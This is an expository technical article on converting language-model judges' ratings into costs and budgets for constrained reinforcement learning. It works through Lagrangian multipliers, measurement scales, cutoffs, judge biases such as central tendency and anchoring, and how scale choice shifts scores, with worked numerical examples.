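# Turning language-model judges' ratings into cost budgets for constrained training

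## How a judge's rating becomes a cost with a budget

A large language model can grade an answer when given the question and grading instructions. Its verdict may be a word such as "unsafe", a number on a scale, or a probability. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge, or a judge. Judges became common because human grading is slow and expensive. Researchers use most judges for evaluation and report the grades as results. They use others in training, where the grades help to change the model being graded.

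In constrained training, the developer converts each grade into a cost, sets a ceiling on the average cost, called the budget, and trains the model to be as useful as possible while the average stays under that ceiling. Unlike "weight harmlessness at 3.7", "no more than 1% of answers may be harmful" is a requirement that people can debate and write down. But a judge usually gives a grade such as "2 out of 5" rather than a percentage, so someone has to decide what cost to assign to a 2 before a budget of 0.05 has any meaning.

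### What a judge supplies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) links the rise of language-model judges to the price of human preference data. In an early prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge is given a user's question and two assistants' answers, and writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It is instructed to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

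*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) distinguishes such pairwise judgments from pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives a number to a single answer. A budget needs these pointwise ratings, on a scale that is supposed to mean the same thing every time. A comparison can show that one answer is worse than another, but, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, it may leave no way to record that both are bad. Statistical models can turn many comparisons into scores, but the zero and unit of those scores are arbitrary, and a ceiling on an average needs both to be fixed.

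Whether it means the same thing depends on the whole set-up. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system with a judge for relevance, lists the parts as the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings and the threshold. It also warns that agreement with other graders does not calibrate a numeric score. Lambert mentions a common trick, running the judge at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes its ratings vary less from run to run but does not correct a judge that is too harsh.

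### The constrained problem

In the usual training loop, as Lambert describes it, the model in training (the policy) writes answers to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. Constrained training adds a cost alongside the reward. Suppose a judge rates the harm in an answer as 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A cost rule, say division by 5, turns the rating into a cost of 0.4. The training code averages the costs over a batch of answers and compares the average with the budget. The developer, not the judge, chooses the cost rule, and often picks the first one that comes to mind.

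The standard mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a problem of choosing actions in sequence so as to maximize reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, write it out for text. The state x is the text so far, the action a is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the old text with that token on the end. The policy π is the language model, seen as a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. With reward r, cost c, budget b and a discount factor γ that shrinks later terms, the problem reads:

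maximize over π: E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ)]

subject to: E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

Here E is the expected value, the average over everything the policy might write. There can be several costs, each with its own budget.

Judges mostly grade finished answers. Lambert notes that many implementations treat an entire answer as one action, and language-model training normally sets γ to 1. Each answer then receives a single cost, at the end, and the constraint simplifies to requiring that the average cost per answer not exceed b. R(π) denotes the policy's average reward and C(π) its average cost.

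### The multiplier

With a budget, the developer sets a limit on the policy's cost, and an algorithm finds how much weight to give the cost against the reward. The developer could instead choose a fixed weight and subtract that multiple of the cost from the reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) explains that no straightforward relation connects the chosen weight to the cost of the resulting policy, so finding a good weight can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

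The tool for this is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

The weight λ, which can never be negative, is the multiplier. (Paternain and colleagues write their constraints as floors under rewards instead of ceilings over costs, which flips a sign and nothing else.) Training alternates between two moves. Holding λ fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy on the combined signal r − λc. Then the multiplier moves:

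λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − b))

where η is a small step size. When the average cost is over the budget, λ rises, and cost weighs more heavily in the next round. When the average is under, λ falls, though never below zero. In practice many systems update both at once, with the policy changing faster than the multiplier.

The judge's numbers are used in both the combined signal and the multiplier update. In the combined signal, only the differences between answers matter. Adding 0.05 to every cost makes every answer look worse by the same amount, so the best policy for a given λ stays the same. In the multiplier update, the extra 0.05 counts in full because the algorithm compares the average cost with a fixed budget. A constant offset can therefore push λ to the wrong value even if the judge ranks and spaces the answers perfectly.

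It is not obvious that this back-and-forth finds the best policy within the budget. For any λ, the highest attainable value of L is at least as high as the best reward within the budget, because a policy within the budget loses nothing to the penalty term. Choosing λ to minimize that highest value gives the tightest bound. For a CMDP, this bound equals the best reward within the budget, although the two can differ in other problems and the usual guarantee of equality does not apply because a CMDP is not a convex problem. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits the result for finite problems to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous states and actions with bounded rewards.

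The argument that the duality gap is zero relies on mixing policies. Given the best policies for two different budgets, some third policy visits every state and action in proportions halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are also halfway between. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which is enough to close the gap. A small gap can remain when the policy is a neural network. The bound on that gap is proportional to the network's approximation error and grows with the size of the multiplier.

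In a demonstration, Paternain and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with two bridges, a short unsafe one and a longer safe one, and required it to stay off the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the longer route. The meaning of a 1% budget is clear here because the agent either crosses the unsafe bridge or doesn't, but it is not clear for a judge's rating of 2 out of 5.

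All of this requires at least one policy strictly inside the budget, a requirement called Slater's condition. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls it mild in practice, because one usually knows of a policy that meets the constraint with room to spare. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) makes the same assumption for language models with safety constraints. The condition keeps the multiplier λ finite, whereas if every policy is over the budget, the update only increases λ. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin φ, the optimal multiplier is at most 1/φ, so a margin of 0.1 caps it at 10.

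The obvious safe policy for a language model is to refuse every request, but whether that policy meets the budget depends on how the judge rates refusals. If the judge never gives a rating below 1 out of 5, even for a polite refusal, then dividing ratings by 5 makes the average cost at least 0.2, and no policy can meet a budget of 0.15.

### Why averages need equal steps

On a harm scale from 0 (none) to 5 (severe), a 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 0 to 1. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) calls a scale ordinal if it gives only order, as mineral hardness does, and interval if its steps are also equal, as in Celsius. Any relabelling that preserves order keeps all the information in an ordinal scale, whereas an interval scale permits only relabellings of the form ax + b, where a is positive. A statistic suits a scale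 if it still marks the same point on the scale after any permitted relabelling. Medians and percentiles do so under any order-preserving relabelling, but means do so only under linear ones.

The steps between ratings may not be equal, even though evenly spaced numerals make ratings look like an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of people rating their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, where there is no obvious reason to think that going from 5 to 6 takes the same increase in conviction as going from 6 to 7.

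Let s be the rating. Comparing two policies shows how this affects a budget. Policy A's answers are always slightly off, and each gets a 1. Policy B gets a 0 on 90% of its answers and a 5 on the other 10%.

With the cost s/5, policy A averages 0.20 and policy B averages 0.10, so only B meets a budget of 0.15. With the cost (s/5)², A averages 0.04, but B still averages 0.10 because its costs are all 0 or 1, which squaring doesn't change. Only A meets a budget of 0.05 under this rule. The judge's ratings are the same in both cases, and both cost rules put them in the same order.

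No budget on the squared scale reproduces the original decision, because any budget high enough for B to meet is also high enough for A. Squaring the old budget of 0.15, for example, gives 0.0225, which neither policy meets. B has the lower average cost when the exponent is below about 1.43, and A does when it is above. The judge's output gives no reason to choose an exponent on one side rather than the other. The exponent determines how many slightly bad answers count as much as one terrible answer, so someone has to make that judgment before the average means anything.

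A linear change is harmless if the budget changes with it. If every cost c becomes ac + d, with a > 0, the average becomes aC(π) + d, and a budget of ab + d allows exactly the same policies. The multiplier is divided by a.

One can object that this is too strict. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often average ordinal scores, and that the results are often fruitful; he wanted caution, not a ban. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* argues that some scales fall between the two classes, and a harm scale could well be one of them. A developer may be sure that the step from 4 to 5 is bigger than the step from 0 to 1 without knowing by what factor. That knowledge is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because the exponents 1.2 and 2 are both consistent with it and give opposite answers.

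### Cutoffs

A cutoff is the score at which a single output counts as a violation or a filter blocks it, while a budget applies to an average or total over multiple outputs.

With a cutoff of 3 on the harm scale, policy A has no answers above the cutoff and policy B has 10%. Relabeling each score s as (s/5)² moves the cutoff to 0.36 and leaves both shares unchanged. The same holds for any strictly increasing map f, because f(s) is greater than f(k) exactly when the score s is greater than the cutoff k. The cutoff must go through the same map as the scores. If it stayed at 3 while the scores shrank to between 0 and 1, no answer could exceed it, and the violation rate would drop to zero for both policies.

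An indicator cost is 1 for an answer above the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so its average is the violation rate, and a budget of 0.05 means that at most 5% of answers may be in violation. Policy A meets this budget and policy B does not, under either labelling of the scale. The indicator ignores differences between ratings on the same side of the cutoff, so a 4 and a 5 now count the same, as do a 0 and a 3. Choosing the cutoff is still a value judgment. If it were just above 0 instead of at 3, policy A would be in violation every time and policy B only one time in ten.

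The guarantee also assumes that the map is known. When a developer swaps one judge for another, the scores change by an unknown rule that may not preserve their order. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how two judges can use different parts of the same five-point scale, with one giving every grade from 1 to 5 and the other only 3, 4 and 5. A cutoff between 2 and 3 would then divide the first judge's ratings but leave all of the second judge's ratings on the same side.

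*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) measured how far apart such levels can be. It compared workers' ratings of AI answers to job tasks with scores from 33 judge configurations, on a test set of 4,501 ratings. The workers used a nine-point scale on which 7 or more means usable without edits. They accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. How well a judge ranked answers did little to predict how close its scores were to the workers' ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge put pairs of answers in the workers' order almost equally often (ranking scores of 0.595 and 0.596, where 0.5 is chance), but their average ratings were 4.4 points apart. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 3% of the answers, and the fine-tuned judge accepted about 90%.

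If a rule allowed at most 40% of outputs to score below 7, whether these answers passed would depend on who rated them. They would pass by the workers' ratings, with 38.9% below 7, and by the fine-tuned judge's ratings, with about 10%. They would fail by Opus's ratings, with 97% below 7.

Lyu and Thompson give a short argument for why ranking cannot determine the level of the scores. If each score x for the answers to one task is replaced with ax + b, where a is positive, the answers keep their order, but the choice of b can give the task any average. Since a and b can be chosen separately for each task, all the averages can change freely while every ranking within a task stays perfect.

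A judge can match the workers' mean rating and still accept a different share of answers. One configuration, built on GPT-OSS-120B, came within 0.12 points of the workers' mean, the smallest gap of all 33. But it accepted 78.4% of the answers, 17.3 percentage points more than the workers did, because its scores were clustered near the cutoff. An indicator cost depends on the share of answers accepted, so checking a judge's mean is not enough to validate it.

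The workers rated usefulness at work, not harm, and each answer had only one worker's rating, so the judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with the worker. But random noise in the workers' ratings would not produce consistent gaps of one to three points. The median configuration rated answers 1.18 points lower than the workers did.

Some statistical models for ratings do not assume equal steps between grades. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* recommends one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, in which the chance of each grade depends on the quality of the model under test, the difficulty of the item, the severity of the judge and a separate threshold for each step of the scale. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced. The paper warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that collecting more data does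 not help. With policies A and B, for example, a million more ratings would only confirm both pairs of averages more precisely.

### What a wrong average costs

Even if the scale is fine, the judge may be a little too harsh or too lenient on average. A second example shows how this error affects the policy through the multiplier.

A developer has a bold policy, with reward 1.0 and cost 0.4, and a cautious one, with reward 0.6 and cost 0.1. The budget is 0.2, so the bold policy exceeds it and the cautious one uses only half of it. The developer can mix them by sending a share p of the prompts to the bold policy and the rest to the cautious one. The average cost is then 0.1 + 0.3p, which reaches 0.2 at p = 1/3, where the average reward is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.733. González Hernández and Villarreal (2009), in *Optimal policies for constrained average-cost Markov decision processes*, prove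 for a broad class of such problems that with m constraints some optimal policy mixes at most m + 1 deterministic ones, which means at most two for a single budget.

The multiplier λ is the slope of this trade, the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Going from the cautious policy to the bold one adds 0.4 in reward and 0.3 in cost, so λ = 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. At that value, both policies score about 0.733 on the Lagrangian (1.0 − 1.33 × 0.2 for bold and 0.6 + 1.33 × 0.1 for cautious). Raising the budget from 0.20 to 0.21 increases the best reward by about 0.0133. The same rate holds for any budget between 0.1 and 0.4. Above 0.4, the bold policy fits the budget by itself, so extra budget adds no reward.

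The update rule finds the right λ by overshooting it. Suppose λ starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. The bold policy scores higher at first, and its cost exceeds the budget by 0.2, so λ rises by 0.02 a round. After 67 rounds λ passes 1.33, and the cautious policy scores higher. Its cost is 0.1 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.01 a round until the bold policy scores higher again. Because each rise is twice as large as each fall, the bold policy is used one third of the time in the long run, which is the optimal mixture.

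Now let the judge be wrong while the budget stays at 0.2.

| Judge's error | Measured cost, bold and cautious | Share of bold | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 and 0.10 | 1/3 | 0.733 | 0.20 |
| Adds 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.15 | 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.15 |
| Adds 0.12 | 0.52 and 0.22 | No mixture qualifies | 0.600 (cautious only) | 0.10 |
| Halves every cost | 0.20 and 0.05 | All | 1.000 | 0.40 |

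If the judge overstates the cost by 0.05, the effect is the same as setting the budget to 0.15. The true cost falls to 0.15, and the reward drops by 0.067, which is the multiplier of 1.33 times the error of 0.05. The multiplier still settles around 1.33, so a developer watching it would not notice the error.

When the judge overstates cost by 0.12, even the cautious policy measures 0.22, so no mixture can meet the budget of 0.20, although the cautious policy's true cost is only 0.10. Slater's condition fails once the overstatement reaches 0.10, the margin between the cautious policy's true cost and the budget. The multiplier then grows without bound, increasing the weight on cost until reward has almost no effect on training. In this example, training can only fall back on the cautious policy. A real language model can vary its behavior more, and would keep giving up usefulness for ever smaller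 reductions in measured cost.

Halving is the dangerous case because nothing looks wrong. The bold policy's measured cost is 0.20, exactly the budget, so a multiplier that starts at zero stays there and the budget no longer binds. Reward reaches its maximum of 1.0, but the true cost is 0.40, twice the limit. If the developer had known about the halving and cut the budget to 0.10 as well, the solution would have been the same one-third mixture as before, with a multiplier of 2.67.

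A judge's error can vary across outputs. Suppose the judge is accurate about the cautious policy but underestimates the bold one's cost by 0.1, perhaps because harm in bold answers is harder to detect. The measured costs are then 0.10 for the cautious policy and 0.30 for the bold one, and the best mixture uses each half the time, for a reward of 0.8. Training has shifted toward the outputs whose cost the judge underestimates, so the mixture's true cost is 0.25 while the logged average is 0.20.

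## How the choice of grading scale changes a judge's scores

A developer who asks a judge for a harm rating has to choose a scale, and 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 all look reasonable. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's assessment stays the same when the scale changes. If it did, dividing each rating by the top of its scale would make the ratings comparable, and a budget of 0.05 would mean the same thing on all three scales.

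Six judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B) scored 5,497 items from six benchmarks on each of the three scales. Twelve graduate students rated 150 of the items, 25 from each benchmark, also on all three scales, with about a week between sessions. Both the students and the judges could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5 or the equivalent 7.4 out of 10, so the scales differed in numeric range but not in how many grades they offered.

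### Measuring agreement on the level

Pearson correlation, the usual way to compare a judge with people, ignores level, meaning how high the scores are on average. Suppose people rate the harm in three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the judge rates them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but if costs are ratings divided by 5, the judge's average cost is too high by 0.2. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found the same gap between ranking and level that Lyu and Thompson found. Twelve judges graded 977 Brazilian exam essays, and their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, while their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

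Li and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead, in a version that measures absolute agreement. For n items and k raters it is:

ICC = (M_I − M_E) / (M_I + (k − 1)M_E + (k/n)(M_R − M_E))

M_I measures how much the items' average scores differ, M_R measures how much the raters' average scores differ, and M_E measures the disagreement that remains after accounting for both. In the example above, M_I is 2, M_R is 1.5 and M_E is 0, so the ICC is about 0.67. A judge that halves every score, giving 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 where people give 1, 3 and 5, also has a correlation of 1, but its ICC is 0.58. Constant offsets and halved scores both shift a budget, so the ICC suits this purpose better than correlation does.

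The ICC still doesn't measure mean bias, because it also depends on how varied the items are. If people give 0, 2 and 4 and the judge gives 1, 3 and 5, the offset is one point as before, but the ICC rises to 0.89. Li and colleagues therefore also report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two panels' scores, as a share of the scale. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the mean bias, so it may be smaller than this error but not larger.

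### The same items on three ranges

The numbers below are all ICCs. The first column of numbers compares each judge's scores on the 0–5 scale with its scores on the 0–10 scale, after rescaling both to 0–1. The other columns compare the average human score with the average score of the six judges.

| Benchmark | Same judge, 0–5 and 0–10 | People and judges, 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
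| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.941 | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.952 | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.955 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.828 | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.794 | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench (chat answers) | 0.726 | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | – | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

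Judges were consistent across ranges when the question was fairly definite, such as whether a text is toxic, but much less consistent when the question was about overall quality. Mistral 7B's two sets of scores on MT-Bench had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of only 0.433.

Across all items, judges' scores agreed most with people's on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. Mean absolute error was also lowest for 0–5 (0.111), followed by 0–100 (0.115) and 0–10 (0.122). But the gaps are small, and 0–5 did best on only four of the six benchmarks, each with 25 items. Li and colleagues also reran Llama and Gemini at four sampling temperatures. The 0–5 scale did better than 0–10 in all eight comparisons, but 0–100 matched or narrowly exceeded 0–5 in three. The evidence against using 0–10 is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing 0–5 over 0–100.

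Pooling the benchmarks also makes the judges look more reliable than they are. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the six judges' average score was 0.944 over all items, close to the 0.957 for the twelve people. On summaries alone, it was 0.573 for the judges and 0.930 for the people. A training run that uses a single judge would get even less reliable scores. If the average of k raters has reliability R, one rater has reliability R/(k − (k − 1)R), which is about 0.18 for a single judge on the summaries.

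Toxicity is the benchmark closest to a safety cost, and it shows that a high ICC does not guarantee small errors. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.862 for toxicity, far higher than the 0.582 for summaries, yet the mean absolute error was also larger, at 0.130 against 0.100. The toxicity items ranged so widely that sizable errors hardly lowered the ICC. A budget of 0.05 would be less than half the mean error. The prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it listed five things to consider, including stereotypes and intent to harm, but did not define what a 2 or a 4 means.

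### What a new range does to an average

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen score ranges, changing nothing else, and rescaled every score to 0–100. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding chat prompts, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average hardly changed between the 0–5 scale (86.5) and the 0–10 scale (86.8).

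A four-point difference in score can determine whether answers meet a cost budget. If the cost is the shortfall from a perfect score, the same Arena-Hard answers have an average cost of 0.026 on the 0–5 scale and 0.067 on the 0–10 scale, so they meet a budget of 0.05 on the first scale but exceed it on the second.

Part of the cause seems to be that judges tend to give round numbers. When the range ran from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which rescales to 80. On the 0–5 scale, it gave a 5, which rescales to 100, in 78.9% of cases. The 6.2–7.2 range is unlikely to be used in a real system, but it makes the mechanism easy to see. Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped a lot where answers are plainly right or wrong. On the mathematics problems, the share of scores more than 10 points away from their 0–5 counterparts fell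 from 64.8% to 3.2%, while on Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

Changing the scale affected some judges' scores far more than others'. In a less contrived test, which replaced the 0–5 scale with a range of 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

### Judges that avoid the ends

Rescaling also fails when a judge rarely gives the extreme grades, which is called central tendency bias in human raters. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, looked for this bias in the scoring of a test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave several judges 597 drawings, about 100 at each score.

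GPT-5 came within one point of the clinical score 92% of the time, about as often as the best image model trained for the task. Its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. It scored 57 of the 97 true 0s as 1, and 60 of the 100 true 5s as 4, giving a 5 to only 22 of them. It could use the top grade, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings whose true score was 4. Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised accuracy on the true 5s from 22% to 52%, but on the true 0s only from 35% to 41%. The researchers suspected that medical language made the grading cautious, so they removed it, but accuracy on the true 5s dropped to 5%.

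Suppose a harm judge makes these two errors at the same rates on a scale where 0 is harmless, 5 is severe, and a rating of s has cost s/5. A policy writes 95% harmless answers and 5% severe ones, so its true average cost is 0.05. Scoring 59% of the harmless answers as 1 adds 0.95 × 0.59 × 0.2, or 0.112. Scoring 60% of the severe answers as 4 subtracts 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.2, or 0.006. The measured average is about 0.156, roughly three times the true one, because the two error rates are nearly equal but harmless answers outnumber severe ones nineteen to one.

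| Share of severe answers (true cost) | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.156 |
| 0.20 | 0.270 |
| 0.50 | 0.499 |

A policy that never did any harm would still be measured at 0.118, so no policy could meet a budget of 0.05. Compression also shrinks the measured difference between a severe answer and a harmless one to 0.76 of its true size, so even with a corrected budget, the multiplier must be about 1.3 times as large to have the same effect.

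The last row can mislead anyone validating a judge. On a test set with equal numbers of harmless and severe answers, the judge's errors cancel and its average looks almost perfect. Researchers often balance test sets to get enough examples at each grade, as Zhang and colleagues did, but the mean bias that matters is the one on the policy's own outputs.

An indicator cost avoids this problem. If the cutoff is 3, a harmless answer scored 1 still falls below it and a severe answer scored 4 still falls above it, so the measured violation rate is the correct 5%. A cutoff just above 0 would count 59% of the harmless answers as violations.

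Evidence on how common this bias is in judges is mixed, partly because noise in human scores can produce the same pattern. When one person gives an essay a very high score, that score is probably somewhat too high, so even a perfectly fair judge will tend to score the essay lower. Sunkavalli avoided this problem by using four sets of English essays, each with two human raters, sorting the essays by the first rater's score and comparing the judges with the second. The judges' scores were compressed on two sets but not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports another test on essays, in which 36.3% of the human labels were a 4 or 5, but none of the five judges gave those grades to more than 9.3% of the essays on any trait.

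For a mostly safe policy, though, ratings can be biased upward even if the judge has no particular tendency to overrate. Most of the policy's answers lie at the bottom of the scale, and a judge can only err upward on an answer whose true rating is 0. Random mistakes that would cancel in the middle of the scale therefore add up there.

### Separating the judge from the answers

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses another model from educational testing that, like the many-facet Rasch model, separates the quality of the answers from the habits of the judge:

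P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of an answer, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad, and β_k is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher. A budget depends heavily on the thresholds β_k. If they all rise by the same amount, the judge gives lower ratings to the same answers.

The researchers tested seven judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Qwen3, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. They made trivial edits to each grading prompt (typos, line breaks, synonyms) and measured how much the spread of quality within each grade varied from edit to edit, counting values below 0.10 as stable. They also measured the share of variation in the estimated θ that reflects real differences between answers, counting values of at least 0.70 as reliable. No judge passed both tests on every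 criterion. All seven scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on reliability when judging whether a line of dialogue was understandable.

On the dialogue benchmark, a more detailed rubric in the prompt cut the average instability from about 0.22 to 0.16. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's instability from 0.16 to 0.06 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.15 to 0.33.

A finer scale mainly improved reliability. In the conference slides, average reliability rises from about 0.71 with the original scales to 0.93 with a five-point scale, but the first average includes two yes-or-no criteria that the second leaves out. On the three criteria in both averages, reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.93. Moving to seven points did not improve reliability further, and instability rose from 0.20 to 0.25.

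These results don't contradict the study by Li and colleagues, in which the 0–5 scale performed well. That study varied the scale's range and allowed fractions throughout, whereas these results come from varying the number of available grades. A judge also doesn't always use all the grades available. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half points, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5.

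A uniformly harsh judge can pass both of these tests, so the researchers also compared the judges' scores with human scores. On text tasks, individual scores correlated moderately (0.2 to 0.5), and the judges' estimates of quality rose with the human scores, though at different rates. The researchers suggest that rescaling may fix part of that mismatch. On image tasks, the correlations were close to zero, which suggests that the judges were measuring something else, and rescaling can't fix that.

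### The most likely score and the mean score

Before a judge model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each possible grade. At temperature 0, it outputs the most likely one, the mode. The developer can instead take the mean, weighting each grade by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns 70% probability to a harm rating of 0 and 30% to a rating of 5. The mode is 0 and the mean is 1.5, so dividing by 5 gives a cost of 0 from the mode and 0.3 from the mean.

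If the probabilities are right, 30 of every 100 such answers are severe. The mean gives the correct average cost of 0.3, while the mode gives 0. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that the mode gives any two answers with the same most likely grade the same score, however different their other probabilities are.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using the mean of a judge's score distribution with using its mode, on pairs of answers where people had a clear preference. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. Much of the difference came from the 17% of pairs where the mode gave both answers the same score. The mean was right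 on 72% of those pairs. With 99 grades instead of 9, the mode tied on 20% of pairs.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the benefit of using the mean. After writing an explanation, GPT-4o put nearly all the probability on one grade, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. A developer who wants the cost to reflect the judge's uncertainty may do better to ask for the grade without an explanation, although an explanation helps in finding out why a judge is wrong.

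These experiments tested which answer scored higher, not whether the average score was correct, so they support using the mean for ranking more directly than for setting budgets. A budget needs accurate probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge's probabilities were often inaccurate when it chose between two answers. When the judge's token probabilities gave the first answer a 20% chance or less of winning (3% on average), that answer won 31% of the time. If a harm judge were as overconfident, the mean would miss most of the rare severe cases it is supposed to catch. Asking the judge to state a probability in words gave an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities.

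For judges that don't expose their probabilities, averaging several sampled ratings approximates the mean. Sampled ratings usually vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same answer. Averaging doesn't remove a judge's bias, however. Sunkavalli found that repeated calls gave consistent scores, but each judge still erred in its own direction.

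The developer should also turn each possible grade into a cost before averaging, because averaging first can give a different result unless the cost rule is linear. With the squared cost (s/5)², the answer with a 30% chance of a 5 has an expected cost of 0.3, but applying the same formula to its mean score of 1.5 gives only 0.09. With a cutoff of 3, the chance of a violation is 0.3, but the mean score is below the cutoff and counts as no violation.

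Switching from the mode to the mean is also a reason to reconsider the budget. If a judge assigns a harmless answer a 90% probability of a 0 and a 10% probability of a 1, the mode gives a cost of 0 and the mean gives a cost of 0.02. For a policy whose answers are almost all harmless, scores like this alone use up two fifths of a budget of 0.05.

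## How an earlier score in the prompt shifts a new rating

An earlier score in the prompt can change a judge's rating even when the answer, rubric and scale stay the same. This can easily happen in systems that send weak answers back for revision. For example, the judge gives a draft 2.5 out of 5, the writing model revises it, and the software sends the new version to the judge with a note that the last attempt scored 2.5.

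People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call the anchoring effect. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

### Three versions of one prompt

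In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do something similar. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored these answers from 0 to 5, the range on which Li and colleagues had found that judges agreed most closely with people. A score of 4.0 or more counted as acceptance.

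Each judge scored every answer under three conditions:

- **No metadata:** the prompt held only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- **Revision notice:** the prompt also told the judge that the answer was a revision.
- **Full metadata:** the prompt gave the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99.

The prior score was always below the cutoff because an accepted answer would not be sent back for revision. The experiment used four sampling temperatures and 100 calls for every combination, making 192,000 evaluation attempts in total, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

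The prior scores were random, so they carried no information about the answers, but the judges could not detect this. A person told that a colleague had given the last draft a 2 might also look harder for faults. The experiment therefore tests whether a new rating is independent of an old one, as a budget requires, not whether the judge is unreasonable.

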